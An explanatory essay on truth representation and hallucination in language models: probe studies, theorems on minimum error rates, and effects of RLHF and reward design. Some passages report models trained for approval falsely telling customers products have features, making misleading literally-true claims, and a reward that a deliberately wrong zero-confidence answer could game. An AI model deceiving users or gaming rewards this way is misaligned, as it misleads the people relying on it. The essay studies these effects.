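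In one version, some agents were reliable on every operator. The network then treated a new agent with a good record as reliable even on an operator for which it had seen no examples from that agent. In another version, each established agent was right about a different pair of operators. The network then showed no clear pattern, and it gave mostly wrong answers for the new agent with the best record. Both sets of training data included the correct meaning of every operator, but the network could use this only when reliability in one area went with reliability in another.

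Real texts seldom come with such a clear label of who is writing. The hypothesis also implies that the model responds to the marks of a reliable writer, so a false claim in careful encyclopaedic prose could count as truthful. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know which features define the persona, or whether these are superficial.

### Looking for truth inside the model

If a model represents whether statements are true, it should be possible to find this in its activations, the long lists of numbers that its layers compute for each token. The usual tool is a probe, a simple classifier. Researchers run many statements, labelled true or false, through the model and record the activations at one layer, usually at the last token. They then fit the probe to predict the labels from the activations alone. A linear probe gives each activation a weight, adds up the results, and converts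 the sum into a probability:

$$\Pr(\text{true}\mid h)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-w\cdot h}}$$

Here *h* is the list of activations and *w* is the list of weights, which researchers call a truth direction. The important test is on statements unlike those used to fit the probe, because a probe that has only learned facts about cities will fail on statements about chemistry.

Levinstein and Herrmann repeated Azaria and Mitchell's probe study on LLaMA 30B, a base model. Probes fitted to statements about animals, cities, companies and other topics classified unseen scientific facts with 81% to 83% accuracy. Levinstein and Herrmann then negated these statements, so that "The earth orbits the sun" became "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Accuracy fell to between 37% and 41%, worse than chance. They fitted new probes to all the original statements, including the scientific facts, plus 550 negated statements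 about companies. These probes classified the negated facts with only 53% to 60% accuracy.

Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probes had probably picked up a feature that correlates with truth in the original statements. This could be how often the main words occur together, since "earth", "orbit" and "sun" go together with or without "not". The result counts against the probes as lie detectors, but it doesn't show that the model has no representation of truth. Levinstein and Herrmann treat whether models have beliefs as a largely empirical question.

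Marks and Tegmark reported better results in 2023 with linear probes, which carried over from one kind of statement to another. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compared their results with those of a classifier given only the wording. Probes fitted to comparisons between numbers were 97% accurate on Spanish–English translations in both a 13-billion- and a 70-billion-parameter model, while the wording-only classifier was 49% accurate. The two kinds of statement have no obvious superficial feature in common. But when the probes were fitted only to "larger than" statements and tested on "smaller than" statements, accuracy was 7% in the smaller model and 55% in the larger one. A probe that scores 7% on a two-way choice has the answers almost exactly reversed, as would a rule such as "true if the bigger number comes first".

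A probe's accuracy also depends on the layer it reads. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, fitted probes at every layer of a 32-layer Llama model that had been through later training. By layer 4, probes could separate true from false sentences like "The city of Paris is in France" almost perfectly. But between layers 4 and 10 they labelled true sentences containing "not" as false, and false ones as true. Probes classified both kinds of sentence correctly only from the middle layers onward. This can't explain Levinstein and Herrmann's failure, because they used late layers, though of an older model.

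At layer 25, a probe fitted to simple sums such as 37 + 15 = 52 also separated true from false statements about cities. It gave the true statement the higher score in about 96% of true–false pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Probes transferred poorly when the model had to keep track of intermediate results. A probe fitted to statements about two cities scored 57% on statements about how many of five cities are in a given country, while a probe fitted to those counting statements scored 82%.

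Irrelevant context can also change a probe's output. The output for "The children are wet" should change when the sentence follows "Four children are playing in some water". *Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) found that it did, but that irrelevant sentences, and even strings of random characters, also changed the probes' outputs. For probes fitted without any context, the irrelevant text often had about as large an effect as the relevant sentence. Fitting them to examples with context reduced the problem but did not remove it.

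Schouten and colleagues also changed the model's activations directly, shifting the representation of a supporting sentence towards "false". The probe's probability for the supported statement fell by up to about ten percentage points. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because it suggests the model uses the direction when it relates one sentence to another.

Sometimes a model has no information about whether a statement is true. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2026) included statements such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate", where both names are invented. Probes fitted only to true and false statements often confidently classified these as one or the other. Across 16 models with about 3 to 14 billion parameters, a probe with "neither" as a third option was more accurate and carried over better to new topics. The directions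 for "true" and "false" were not exact opposites. A low score for truth can therefore mean that the model has no information, as it would for the unpublished birthday of the little-known botanist.

Most of these statements are short and artificial. Servedio et al. (2025) warn that earlier findings often depend on such sentences and may not carry over to text that a model writes itself. With that reservation, the probe studies make it implausible that models are completely blind to truth. Some models, including base models, contain information that separates true simple statements from false ones, and the wording of the statements doesn't fully account for it. The studies have not established that a model has one general representation of truth that covers every kind of statement.

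Another approach is to ignore the activations and test whether a model's answers are consistent with one another. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) asked models 16 differently framed questions about each of 500 cases in three areas. In one area, the questions asked for probabilities, decisions or bets about whether a patient had chronic kidney disease. Smolin and Wilder inferred a single degree of belief from some of a model's answers and used it to predict the others. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked pairs of cases correctly roughly 80% to 95% of the time. Weaker models were much less consistent.

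This is a problem for the view that a model could only have beliefs about tokens, since the inferred number is most naturally read as a belief about the patient's kidneys. It doesn't show that the belief is accurate, because a model can be consistently wrong. It also doesn't isolate the effect of learning to predict text, because models that follow such instructions have normally had further training.

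### Representing a truth and saying it

Even a base model that perfectly distinguished truth from falsehood would not reliably state truths, because it is trained to predict how a text continues. If the text promotes a conspiracy theory, the likely continuation promotes it too.

Joshi and colleagues observed this in their arithmetic networks. Just before the network produced an answer, they used one probe to read off the correct result and another to read off the incorrect one. Depending on the agent, the first probe was right 92% to 100% of the time and the second 79% to 96%. Control probes for an unrelated operation were right only 45% to 48% and 24% to 25% of the time. The network had apparently computed both results and then output the one that suited the agent. Next-token prediction rewards this even when the agent is unreliable and the answer is wrong.

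Full-sized models show a similar gap between activations and answers. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2025) found in *Language Models Know More Than They Show* that activations contain information about whether the model's own answer is correct, but that the signal differs between types of task. Armstrong and colleagues measured the gap by fitting a direction in the activations to 50 labelled TruthfulQA questions and using it to choose among the answers to the others. This method was right on 72% to 81% of those questions, compared with 29% to 40% when choosing by the models' probabilities.

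That comparison probably exaggerates what the models represent, because a direction fitted to TruthfulQA can exploit patterns in how its true and false answers are written. On the more practical task of judging single answers, the direction ranked a correct answer above an incorrect one 69% of the time, compared with 58% for the model's own probabilities. The paper has also appeared under the title *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says? Mostly Not*, which suggests that the stronger conclusion has been abandoned.

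The activations can also contain the same error as the answer. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don’t Know?*, argue that internal states mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something it has learned, not whether the answer is true. They found that one kind of hallucination forms a distinct cluster in the activations, while another largely overlaps with correct answers. If they are right, a birthday that the model made up might be detectable from its activations, but a misprint it had learned from many web pages would look like any other fact. Training the model to say what it represents could then remove the invented date but would leave the misprint in place.

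## What next-token prediction proves about error

Later training may teach a model to report the information it represents, but a base model has no information about a birthday that its training text never mentions. Several theorems show that such gaps force a base model that predicts text well to produce falsehoods at some minimum rate, even if every sentence in its training text is true. This minimum is high for some kinds of fact and zero for others.

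### Facts that no rule predicts

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) distinguishes arbitrary facts from systematic ones. The fact that 572 is less than 120,523 is systematic, because a model that has learned how numbers work can get it right without having seen that pair. The paper's example of an arbitrary fact is that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich for lunch at Salumeria last Tuesday. No rule predicts her lunch from other people's, so a model that hasn't seen a post about it can't distinguish this fact from the many false statements of the same form.

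They make the setting easy for the model. The training documents are independent draws from a source that never changes, each contains at most one fact, and all the facts are true. Nobody asks the model anything, so no misleading question can cause an error. They also assume that falsehoods vastly outnumber facts, and that the training text makes no unseen statement likelier than any other. Then, with at least 99% probability over the choice of training documents,

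$$\text{hallucination rate}\;\ge\;\text{singleton rate}-\text{miscalibration}-300\,\frac{\text{number of facts}}{\text{number of falsehoods}}-\frac{7}{\sqrt n}$$

Here *n* is the number of training documents, and the singleton rate is the number of facts that appear in exactly one of them, divided by *n*. Miscalibration measures how far the model's probabilities for groups of statements differ from how often the source produces such statements. If half of all posts about lunches appear exactly once, a calibrated model would invent about half of the lunches it reports, because the last two terms are tiny for a large collection of this kind.

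The bound is much less useful for birthdays. Each person has one true birthday and 364 false ones, so the third term alone is 300/364, or 0.82. The formula would give a minimum below zero unless more than 82% of birthdays were singletons.

### Turning a language model into a classifier

The 2026 *Nature* article by Kalai, Vempala and colleagues gives a sharper result that also covers questions and counts "I don't know" as a valid response. It compares producing a valid response with judging whether a response is valid. Judging is easier, and a calibrated model that does it badly must also be bad at producing valid responses.

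For each question, the plausible responses divide into a set *V* of valid ones and a set *E* of errors. For the botanist's birthday, *V* contains "12 October" and "I don't know", and *E* contains the other 364 dates. In a hypothetical test, a classifier has to label each response as valid or as an error. Half of the test items are valid responses, drawn in proportion to their frequency in the training text, and half are errors drawn uniformly at random from *E*.

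Any language model can serve as such a classifier without further training. One looks up the probability *p̂* that the model gives to the response and compares it with a threshold:

$$\hat f(x)=\begin{cases}\text{valid} & \text{if } \hat p(x)>1/|E|\\ \text{error} & \text{if } \hat p(x)\le 1/|E|\end{cases}$$

The threshold is the probability each error would have if the model spread everything evenly over the errors. Theorem 1 then states that, for any model and any training distribution free of errors,

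$$\text{err}\;\ge\;2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}-\frac{|V|}{|E|}-\delta$$

The left side, err, is the share of all the model's responses that are errors, counting abstentions as valid. err<sub>iiv</sub> is the share of test items that the classifier gets wrong ("iiv" is short for "is it valid"), and *δ* is a measure of miscalibration. When there are many questions, |*V*| is the largest number of valid responses to any one question, and |*E*| is the smallest number of errors for any one question.

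Suppose a model faces birthday questions, misclassifies 10% of the test items, and has a *δ* of 0.01. Then

$$\text{err}\;\ge\;2(0.10)-\frac{2}{364}-0.01\;\approx\;0.200-0.0055-0.01\;\approx\;0.18$$

At least about 18% of its responses are false, although it learned from text that contained no falsehoods.

The proof treats responses above and below the threshold separately. Above it, the classifier wrongly accepts every error. Each of these errors makes up 1/(2|*E*|) of the test, but the model produces it with a probability of more than 1/|*E*|, so these errors are at least twice as common in the model's output as in the test. Below the threshold, the classifier wrongly rejects every valid response. Valid responses make up half of the test, so doubling the rate of these wrongful rejections gives the share of training responses below the threshold. The share of the model's output below the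 threshold is within *δ* of that figure. Valid responses below the threshold make up at most |*V*|/|*E*| of the model's total output, because each has a probability of 1/|*E*| or less, and the rest of the output below the threshold must be errors.

For the botanist, a model with a flat distribution gives each date a probability of 1/365, just under the threshold of 1/364. The classifier therefore rejects all 365 dates, including the right one. If texts that raise the question always give the date, the classifier gets every valid item wrong and every error item right, so err<sub>iiv</sub> is 50%. No response has a probability above the threshold, so *δ* is zero and the lower bound on the model's error rate is 1 − 2/364, or 99.5%. Its actual error rate is 364/365, or 99.7%.

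### Why prediction keeps miscalibration small

Let *T* be the set of responses above the threshold. The miscalibration term is the difference between how often the model's output falls in *T* and how often the training text does:

$$\delta=\big|\hat p(T)-p(T)\big|$$

One can estimate *δ* by drawing samples from both. A small *δ* is a weak requirement, because a model that gives every response the same probability meets it without having learned anything.

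Minimising cross-entropy, the average penalty that training drives down, tends to make *δ* small. Suppose 70% of training responses lie in *T*, but the model gives them only 60% of its probability. One could adjust the model by multiplying every probability in *T* by a factor *s* and then rescaling all of them so that they add up to 1. The average penalty becomes

$$\mathcal L(s)=\text{constant}-p(T)\ln s+\ln\!\big(s\,\hat p(T)+1-\hat p(T)\big)$$

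and its slope at *s* = 1, where nothing has changed yet, is *p̂*(*T*) − *p*(*T*). In the example the slope is −0.1, so increasing *s* a little lowers the penalty. The best value is about 1.56, which raises the model's share from 60% to exactly 70% and saves 0.022 per response.

The size of this slope is always *δ*. A model with a large *δ* has therefore missed an easy improvement, and a training procedure that keeps moving downhill should find it if the network is flexible enough to at least approximate the adjustment. This argument is a good reason to expect base models to be calibrated in this sense, but it doesn't prove that each of them is. Kalai and colleagues also cite measurements showing related forms of calibration in real base models.

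### The singleton rate

Theorem 1 gives an error rate only once the misclassification rate is known. For arbitrary facts, one can estimate the minimum error rate from the training text, using a method that Alan Turing devised and I. J. Good published in 1953. The method estimates the chance that the next item drawn from a source will be missing from the sample. The estimate is the share of the sample made up of items that occur once.

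Suppose a collection of text mentions birthdays 1,000 times, and 200 of those are the only mention of that person's birthday. If we remove one mention at random, there is a 20% chance that the person's birthday doesn't appear in the other 999. The next mention added to the collection should therefore also have about a 20% chance of being about someone new.

Theorem 3 applies this to questions that each have one correct answer, chosen at random and independently of the others. The singleton rate sr is now the number of questions that the training text answers exactly once, divided by the number *N* of training examples. With at least 99% probability, any training method produces a model for which

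$$\text{err}\;\ge\;\text{sr}-\frac{2}{\min|E|}-\frac{35+6\ln N}{\sqrt N}-\delta$$

The supplementary proof by Kalai and colleagues starts from the fact that a finished model can't depend on an answer its training text never gives. We may therefore imagine training the model first and drawing the correct answer afterwards. However the classifier has labelled the 365 dates, it will on average misclassify half of the test items for that question. Theorem 1 doubles the misclassification rate to get a lower bound on the model's error rate. The error rate must therefore be at least the share of questions whose answers are missing from the training text, minus the small corrections. The singleton rate estimates that share.

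For these missing facts, the second premise of the argument from training is correct. If the botanist had been born on 13 October and no training text included the date, the base model would be the same. The proof does not show this for facts that the text contains.

Kalai and colleagues illustrate the theorem with a hypothetical training set in which 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, so base models should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. This lower bound is an approximation for very large training sets. With a *δ* of 0.01, the full formula gives 18% for a billion examples and only about 7% for a million.

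The singletons matter because they indicate how many people's birthdays never appeared in the training data. The errors concern those people rather than the singletons, so the bound would still hold if a model memorised every birthday that appeared once.

Country capitals are at the other extreme because the training text repeats all of them many times. Their singleton rate is close to zero, so the bound requires no errors, and models rarely get them wrong. Neither capitals nor obscure birthdays follow from a rule, so repetition accounts for the difference.

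The minimum error rate proved for such facts cannot be raised much. Kalai and colleagues describe a perfectly calibrated model that memorises every answer in its training text, spreads its probability evenly over the possible answers to other questions, and abstains as often as the text does. With a singleton rate of 20% and 365 possible dates, its error rate is at most 19.95% plus a term that shrinks as the training set grows.

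More text doesn't necessarily lower the rate. Kalai and Vempala note that in many kinds of data, a constant share of items appears exactly once, however large the collection gets. Developers also remove duplicate documents, which can leave a single copy of a fact that several pages had repeated.

The theorem also assumes that users ask about each person as often as the training text does. Kalai and colleagues call this unrealistic and suggest that real error rates may be even higher. The rates could also be lower if users mostly ask about famous people.

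### Why models invent references

By this reasoning, a base model should rarely invent a book or an article. Few references appear only once, because authors list their publications on their own pages, and indexes and other papers copy the details. Yet made-up references have been among the best-known hallucinations. Kalai and Vempala mention lawyers who were fined $5,000 for submitting research that cited non-existent cases.

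They attribute these errors to limited capacity. A network has to use a fixed number of parameters for everything it learns, so it may fail to store a title accurately even after seeing it many times. The *Nature* article similarly attributes such errors to a poor model, and notes that a database of titles compiled from the same training text would be more reliable.

A simple case shows how a poor model can cause errors that no amount of text will cure. A trigram model, a common type in the 1980s and 1990s, predicts each word from the previous two. "She lost it and was completely out of" should continue with "her mind", and "He lost it and was completely out of" with "his mind". In both cases the model sees only "out of", so it gives both sentences the same probabilities. If these two continuations are the only choices and both sentences are equally common, it errs half the time. Kalai and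 colleagues derive this from a theorem for questions with at least *C* choices and exactly one correct answer:

$$\text{err}\;\ge\;2\left(1-\frac1C\right)\text{opt}$$

Here opt is the lowest misclassification rate that any model of the given type can reach. For the trigram model, *C* is 2 and opt is 1/2, so the formula gives 1/2. The formula has no miscalibration term, so changing the model's confidence can't help.

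*Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026) examines limited memory more directly, using small networks trained to separate facts from non-facts. One network, with 15,145 parameters, or about one per fact, gave some non-facts as much confidence as real facts. Such errors would come from storing many facts in little space, even if the training text repeated each fact often.

*Dreaming Up Authors* (2026) reports, for 9,108 academic papers, that models invent authors more often when a paper is less widely known. In two open models, the activations just before the answer accounted for about 60% of the variation in citation counts (on a logarithmic scale), while the paper's title alone accounted for 13%. Suppressing this signal in the activations made the models invent authors for papers that they otherwise attributed correctly. The singleton theorem doesn't predict a difference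 between a paper mentioned ten times in the training text and one mentioned a thousand times, because an ideal learner could memorise either, but real networks apparently need more repetition than an ideal learner does.

### Experiments on the singleton rate

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the 2023 bound by controlling how often each fact appeared in the training data. They first trained very simple models, which predict each item from the one before it, on 10,000 film records. Each record listed two actors, a film, and its director, genre and year. As the singleton rate rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose roughly linearly from 0% to about 50%. The hallucination rate could stay below the singleton rate because miscalibration also rose.

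They then fine-tuned four small language models on invented biographies, with singleton rates from 15.5% to 99.8%, and again found fewer hallucinations when the rate was lower. Because the models were small and the data artificial, the results are better evidence that hallucinations increase with the singleton rate than of how large the increase would be in a commercial model.

The bound suggests that deliberate miscalibration might reduce hallucination, and Miao and Kearns tested this by repeating a few training examples many times. In the T5-Small model, repeating 5% of the examples ten times near the end of training cut hallucinations by about 40%. In two GPT-2 models, which are closer in design to current chatbots, late repetition increased hallucination, and repetition at the start reduced it by only 8% to 10%.

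Even the 40% covers only hallucinations in biographies that the model produced without being asked a question. Miao and Kearns think that repetition worked by steering the model towards facts it had learned well. Its error rate on direct questions about the biographies dipped slightly and then returned to roughly its earlier level. Steering the model towards better-known people doesn't help a user who asks about an obscure botanist, because the user has already chosen the topic.

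In some fields, a concept's rarity is also a poor guide to which answers will be wrong. *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (2026) reports on recent models that had to match phrases in medical text to codes in a standard vocabulary. There was almost no correlation (−0.04) between how often a concept appeared in 100,000 hospital discharge summaries and how often the models invented a code for it. This doesn't refute the theorem, because the theorem concerns the total error rate of base models and hospital records may be a bad proxy for the models' training text.

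The assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true fails in many sciences. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, drop it for a "frontier" of plausible candidates, such as chemical formulas that resemble known ones. If the candidates a model proposes are true with average probability *γ*, the expected ratio of discoveries to falsehoods among them is

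$$\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}$$

This ratio is one discovery per falsehood when *γ* is 1/2, and one per four falsehoods when *γ* is 1/5. For a missing birthday, where *γ* is 1/365, it is one correct guess per 364 wrong ones.

Uzunoglu and colleagues trained models to propose chemical formulas and changes to DNA sequences, and tested them on results newer than the models' original training data. Models trained on sets with higher singleton rates consistently made more correct proposals. The singleton rate is therefore better understood as measuring how often a calibrated model makes statements that go beyond its training text. How many of those statements are false depends on whether the subject has patterns that allow a good guess.

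### Systems that must answer every question

In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) prove a theorem that doesn't involve probability or calibration. They treat a language model as a computable function, meaning one that a computer program could carry out, and the truth as a function that assigns one correct answer to each question. They show that every computable model errs on some version of the truth.

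The proof uses diagonalisation, a method Georg Cantor invented to compare infinite sets. It numbers the models 0, 1, 2 and so on, counting each stage of a model's training as a separate model, and numbers the questions the same way. It then defines the correct answer to question 0 as anything other than model 0's answer, the correct answer to question 1 as anything other than model 1's answer, and so on, so every model is wrong at least once. To make every model wrong infinitely often, it defines the correct answer to question *i* as one that differs from the answers of all models from 0 to *i*. Model 5, for example, is then wrong on question 5 and every later question.

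Xu and colleagues construct this truth only to contradict the models, and their proof gives no reason to think that facts about birthdays or capitals behave like it. They also give more natural cases, such as listing every string of length *n* in a two-letter alphabet. There are 2<sup>n</sup> of these strings, which is over a billion when *n* is 30, so a model whose running time grows more slowly than 2<sup>n</sup> can't list them all once *n* is large enough.

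The theorem does not establish how often users would meet an error, as Suzuki and colleagues argued in their reply. Their proof that errors can be made negligibly rare uses a program that memorises the question-and-answer pairs it has seen and returns an empty text for any other question. With an alphabet of 27 characters and questions of up to 20 characters, their formula requires more than 10<sup>30</sup> training examples.

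They accept that the number is huge, but explain that it would be smaller if they had made assumptions about the structure of language. Their reply succeeds against the impossibility theorem but offers no practical way to avoid errors. The singleton theorem is more relevant to products because it gives an error rate and concerns facts that people ask about.

### Where the bounds stop applying

Kalai and Vempala warn that their result "should *not* be taken to mean that hallucination is inevitable", despite their paper's title. Their theorem and the later ones on arbitrary facts apply to a calibrated base model that answers from memory.

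Theorem 1 formally holds for any model, but the minimum error rate it sets falls as miscalibration (*δ*) grows. If the training text always gives an answer, a model that replies "I don't know" to everything has a *δ* of 1, and the bound allows an error rate of zero. Miscalibration doesn't prevent errors by itself, though. A model that gives 15 June as everyone's birthday has a *δ* of 0.997, so the bound again allows an error rate of zero, but the model gets the birthdays of roughly 364 in 365 people wrong.

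Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, identify a more basic cause of hallucination within the 2023 framework, which is innovation, the probability that a model gives to statements outside its training data. If all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, a model that innovates will with high probability hallucinate, whether or not it is calibrated, and more training data alone won't prevent this. They also point out that the framework counts as a fact anything the source of the training text could produce, including a misprint that the source repeats. The framework's minimum hallucination rate therefore excludes errors that a model copies from its training text.

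Retrieval undermines one step in the proof of Theorem 3. The proof fixes the model's output before drawing the correct answer, which is valid only if the output can't depend on that answer. If a system opens the botanist's page when a user asks about her, its reply does depend on her birthday, provided the page is right. Xu and colleagues also exempt systems with outside knowledge from their theorem, and note that a model can avoid errors by refusing to answer.

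Later training can also produce a model to which these bounds no longer apply. Ordinary text seldom answers a question with "I don't know", so a model that gives this reply whenever it lacks the fact no longer matches the text it learned from. It makes fewer false statements but is no longer calibrated. Whether later training has this effect depends on what developers reward.

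## What later training changes

The third premise of the argument from training is that later training leaves a model as insensitive to truth as before. Fine-tuning on chosen examples still uses next-token prediction, but on better text. Reinforcement learning works differently, so whether the premise holds depends mainly on how it affects a model's sensitivity to truth.

### From prediction to reward

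Next-token prediction needs an existing text to predict. In reinforcement learning the model produces its own responses, and training makes those that a grader scores highly more likely. Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, give the usual objective:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal D,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\Big[r(x,y)-\beta\,\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

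Here *x* is a prompt from the collection *D*, *y* is a response, *π* is the model in training and *r* is the reward. The second term penalizes drifting from *π*<sub>ref</sub>, the model before this stage, and *β* sets the penalty's strength. For each prompt, the best solution multiplies the old probability of each response by *e*<sup>*r*/*β*</sup> and rescales the results to add up to 1.

Suppose a model asked for the little-known botanist's birthday gives a wrong date 99% of the time and replies "I don't know" 1% of the time. If *β* is 0.2 and the grader gives 1 to "I don't know" and 0 to a wrong date, the share of "I don't know" replies rises to 60% in the best solution. If the grader instead gives 1 to any date and 0 to "I don't know", that share falls to 0.007%.

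After this training, the model still outputs a probability for each possible next token, but these probabilities are no longer estimates of how a human text would continue. "It only predicts the next word" therefore still fairly describes the output format, but no longer describes the aim of training.

Shanahan describes the result as a model of human text slightly skewed towards what raters approve of. That description fits training with a large *β*, but recent experiments use small values. Chen, Asai and colleagues set *β* to 0.001 for their larger model, and Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) left out the penalty in *Beyond Binary Rewards*.

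Most of the experiments below use group relative policy optimization, which samples several responses to the same prompt and raises the probability of those that score above the group's average. If every response gets the same score, the model learns nothing from that prompt. The model also can't learn a response it never produces, so it must already say "I don't know" occasionally before this method can teach it to say so more often.

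### Rewarding approval

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people choose the better of two responses. Developers train a second model to predict these choices and use its predictions as the reward for the language model. *The Polite Liar* (DeVilling, 2025) argues that RLHF produces systems indifferent to truth. Raters prefer complete, polished answers and mark down replies that admit uncertainty, so the language model learns to sound as if it knows.

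A rough calculation shows when this would happen. Suppose a rater gives 1 to any answer that seems right, and that a share *f* of wrong answers seem right. An answer with probability *p* of being right then earns, on average,

$$p+(1-p)f$$

If a rater accepts 70% of wrong birthdays, a date picked at random scores about 0.70 on average. The model then does better by admitting ignorance only if the rater scores that above 0.70. If the rater looks up every date, the same guess averages 0.003.

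DeVilling goes too far in concluding that "truth carries no gradient" in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), because a falsehood lowers the reward whenever a rater notices it. His argument is philosophical, and the measured effects of RLHF are mixed. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested RLHF on Llama-3.1-8B as a comparison method in *TruthRL*. It reduced wrong answers from 44.5% to 35.3% on one set of factual questions but increased them from 49.2% to 60.8% on another.

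The effect can be very large when the rater knows less than the model. In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this with 1,200 shopping scenarios in which a customer wants a particular feature but can see only the prices, while the assistant has the product data. They made three versions of the data for the cheapest item, with the feature present, absent or not specified. They compared Llama-3-8b before and after RLHF that rewarded immediate customer satisfaction, using another model to classify the assistant's claims.

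| Product data | Claimed the feature was present, before RLHF | Claimed the feature was present, after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Feature present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Not specified | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Feature absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

Before RLHF, the assistant was 7.4 times as likely to say an item had a feature when it did as when it didn't. After RLHF, it was only 1.4 times as likely, so a customer learns very little from being told that a phone supports 5G.

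Liang and colleagues also estimated what the model represented by asking the question in multiple-choice form and reading the probabilities it gave each answer. Training changed these probabilities much less than it changed the model's claims. Its main effect was to weaken the connection between what the model represented and what it asserted. The researchers score this indifference as 1 minus the strength of the correlation between the two, so a score of 1 means complete indifference. Training raised the model's score by 0.285.

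Satisfaction rose at the same time, and more than 80% of responses got the top rating, but customers were not better off. Misleading statements that were literally true became more common, and each was associated with nearly twice the loss to the customer as before. The models were small, and the shop was designed so that pleasing the customer conflicted with telling the truth. On two other test collections, misleading language increased by only about 4% to 10%. The experiment is strong evidence that training for approval can make a model depart from facts it has been given, but it doesn't show how large the effect would be in commercial products.

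### Rewarding right answers and honest confidence

Replacing approval with a check against known answers doesn't automatically help. A reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one doesn't depend on how sure the model was. OpenAI's 2023 GPT-4 report, cited by Damani and colleagues, provided early evidence that reinforcement learning harms calibration.

Damani and colleagues trained a base model with 7 billion parameters on questions that came with paragraphs of text, after removing some of the paragraphs it needed to answer them. Rewarding only correctness raised its accuracy from 39.7% to 63.0%. After training, the average gap between its stated confidence and its accuracy was 0.37, which is also the share of answers it got wrong, and its confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones no better than chance. These figures imply that it claimed near-certainty on almost every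 question. On six unfamiliar question sets, the gap rose from 0.40 in the base model to 0.46 after training.

Their remedy was to have the model state a confidence *q* with each answer and to subtract a penalty for misjudging it:

$$R=c-(q-c)^2$$

Here *c* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. For an answer with probability *p* of being right, the average reward is

$$p-p(1-q)^2-(1-p)q^2$$

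The expected reward is highest when *q* equals *p*, where it is *p*². A model that is right 60% of the time gets an average reward of 0.36 by stating 60% confidence and only 0.20 by claiming certainty. Because *p*² grows with *p*, the model still does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. Without the first *c* in the formula, a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of zero would get the highest possible reward.

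Accuracy after this training was 62.1%, about one point lower than with the simpler reward, but the calibration gap fell from 0.37 to 0.03. On the unfamiliar question sets the gap was 0.21, which is a large improvement but still reflects a lot of misplaced confidence. Responses also became longer, averaging 249 tokens compared with 92.

Even good calibration gives users no warning, as DeVilling points out, if the model states uncertain answers as plain facts.

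### Rewarding abstention

Wei and colleagues scored a right answer 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −1. An answer with probability *p* of being right scores 2*p* − 1 on average, so answering is better than abstaining only if the model is more than 50% likely to be right.

A three-level reward, which scores "I don't know" between a right and a wrong answer, differs most clearly from a right-or-wrong reward when the model can't answer a question at all. Suppose the model produces one wrong answer and one "I don't know". A right-or-wrong reward gives both −1, so the model learns nothing from comparing them. A three-level reward scores the "I don't know" above the average, which makes it more likely. If most of the sampled answers are right, "I don't know" scores below the average and becomes less likely.

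Llama-3.1-8B was trained on one set of questions and tested on that set's test questions and three other sets, without retrieval. The first two columns of figures below give shares of all questions, averaged over the four sets, and the last two are calculated from the first two.

| Training | Right | Wrong | Coverage | Error rate among answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the released model | 32.1% | 53.1% | 85% | 62% |
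| Fine-tuning on correct answers | 24.8% | 75.2% | 100% | 75% |
| Fine-tuning with "I don't know" for unknown answers | 19.9% | 33.5% | 53% | 63% |
| Reinforcement learning, right or wrong | 36.7% | 63.3% | 100% | 63% |
| Reinforcement learning, three levels | 31.0% | 20.5% | 52% | 40% |

Fine-tuning only on correct answers made the model less truthful. It learned to answer every question, including those it had no information about. In another version, the researchers sampled 256 responses to each training question and changed the target answer to "I don't know" if all of them were wrong. The model then declined almost half of the test questions, but its remaining answers were no more reliable than before. In a second model, Qwen2.5-7B, the same fine-tuning lowered the error rate among answers from 73% to 54%, but the model answered only 21% of the questions.

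With the three-level reward, Llama had about the same coverage and made far fewer errors, so it abstained mostly on questions it would have got wrong. Its share of right answers fell by about one percentage point. Two in five of its answers were still wrong, which is too many for most uses.

Raising the reward for abstaining reduced wrong answers but also lowered accuracy. With retrieval, on the question set used for training, the model answered 26.9% of questions wrongly with a reward of −0.5, 19.4% with a reward of 0, and 15.8% with a reward of 0.5. Accuracy fell from 57.7% to 56.6% and then to 50.5%. By the same arithmetic as before, these rewards make answering worthwhile above 25%, 50% and 75% confidence. *CalibraRL* (2026) instead bases the reward for abstaining on how often the model's other attempts at the same question were right.

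Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, tried several changes to this kind of training on Qwen3-14B and found no consistent gains, though their runs were small, at 504 questions each. Leaving the model unchanged and training a separate component to decide which answers to release worked better. On trivia questions, this component released answers to 30.9% of questions, and 14.5% of those answers were wrong. Filtering by the model's own confidence released answers to 20.2%, and 23.0% of those were wrong. On another set of questions, the component scored worse than a system that always abstains.

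### Longer answers

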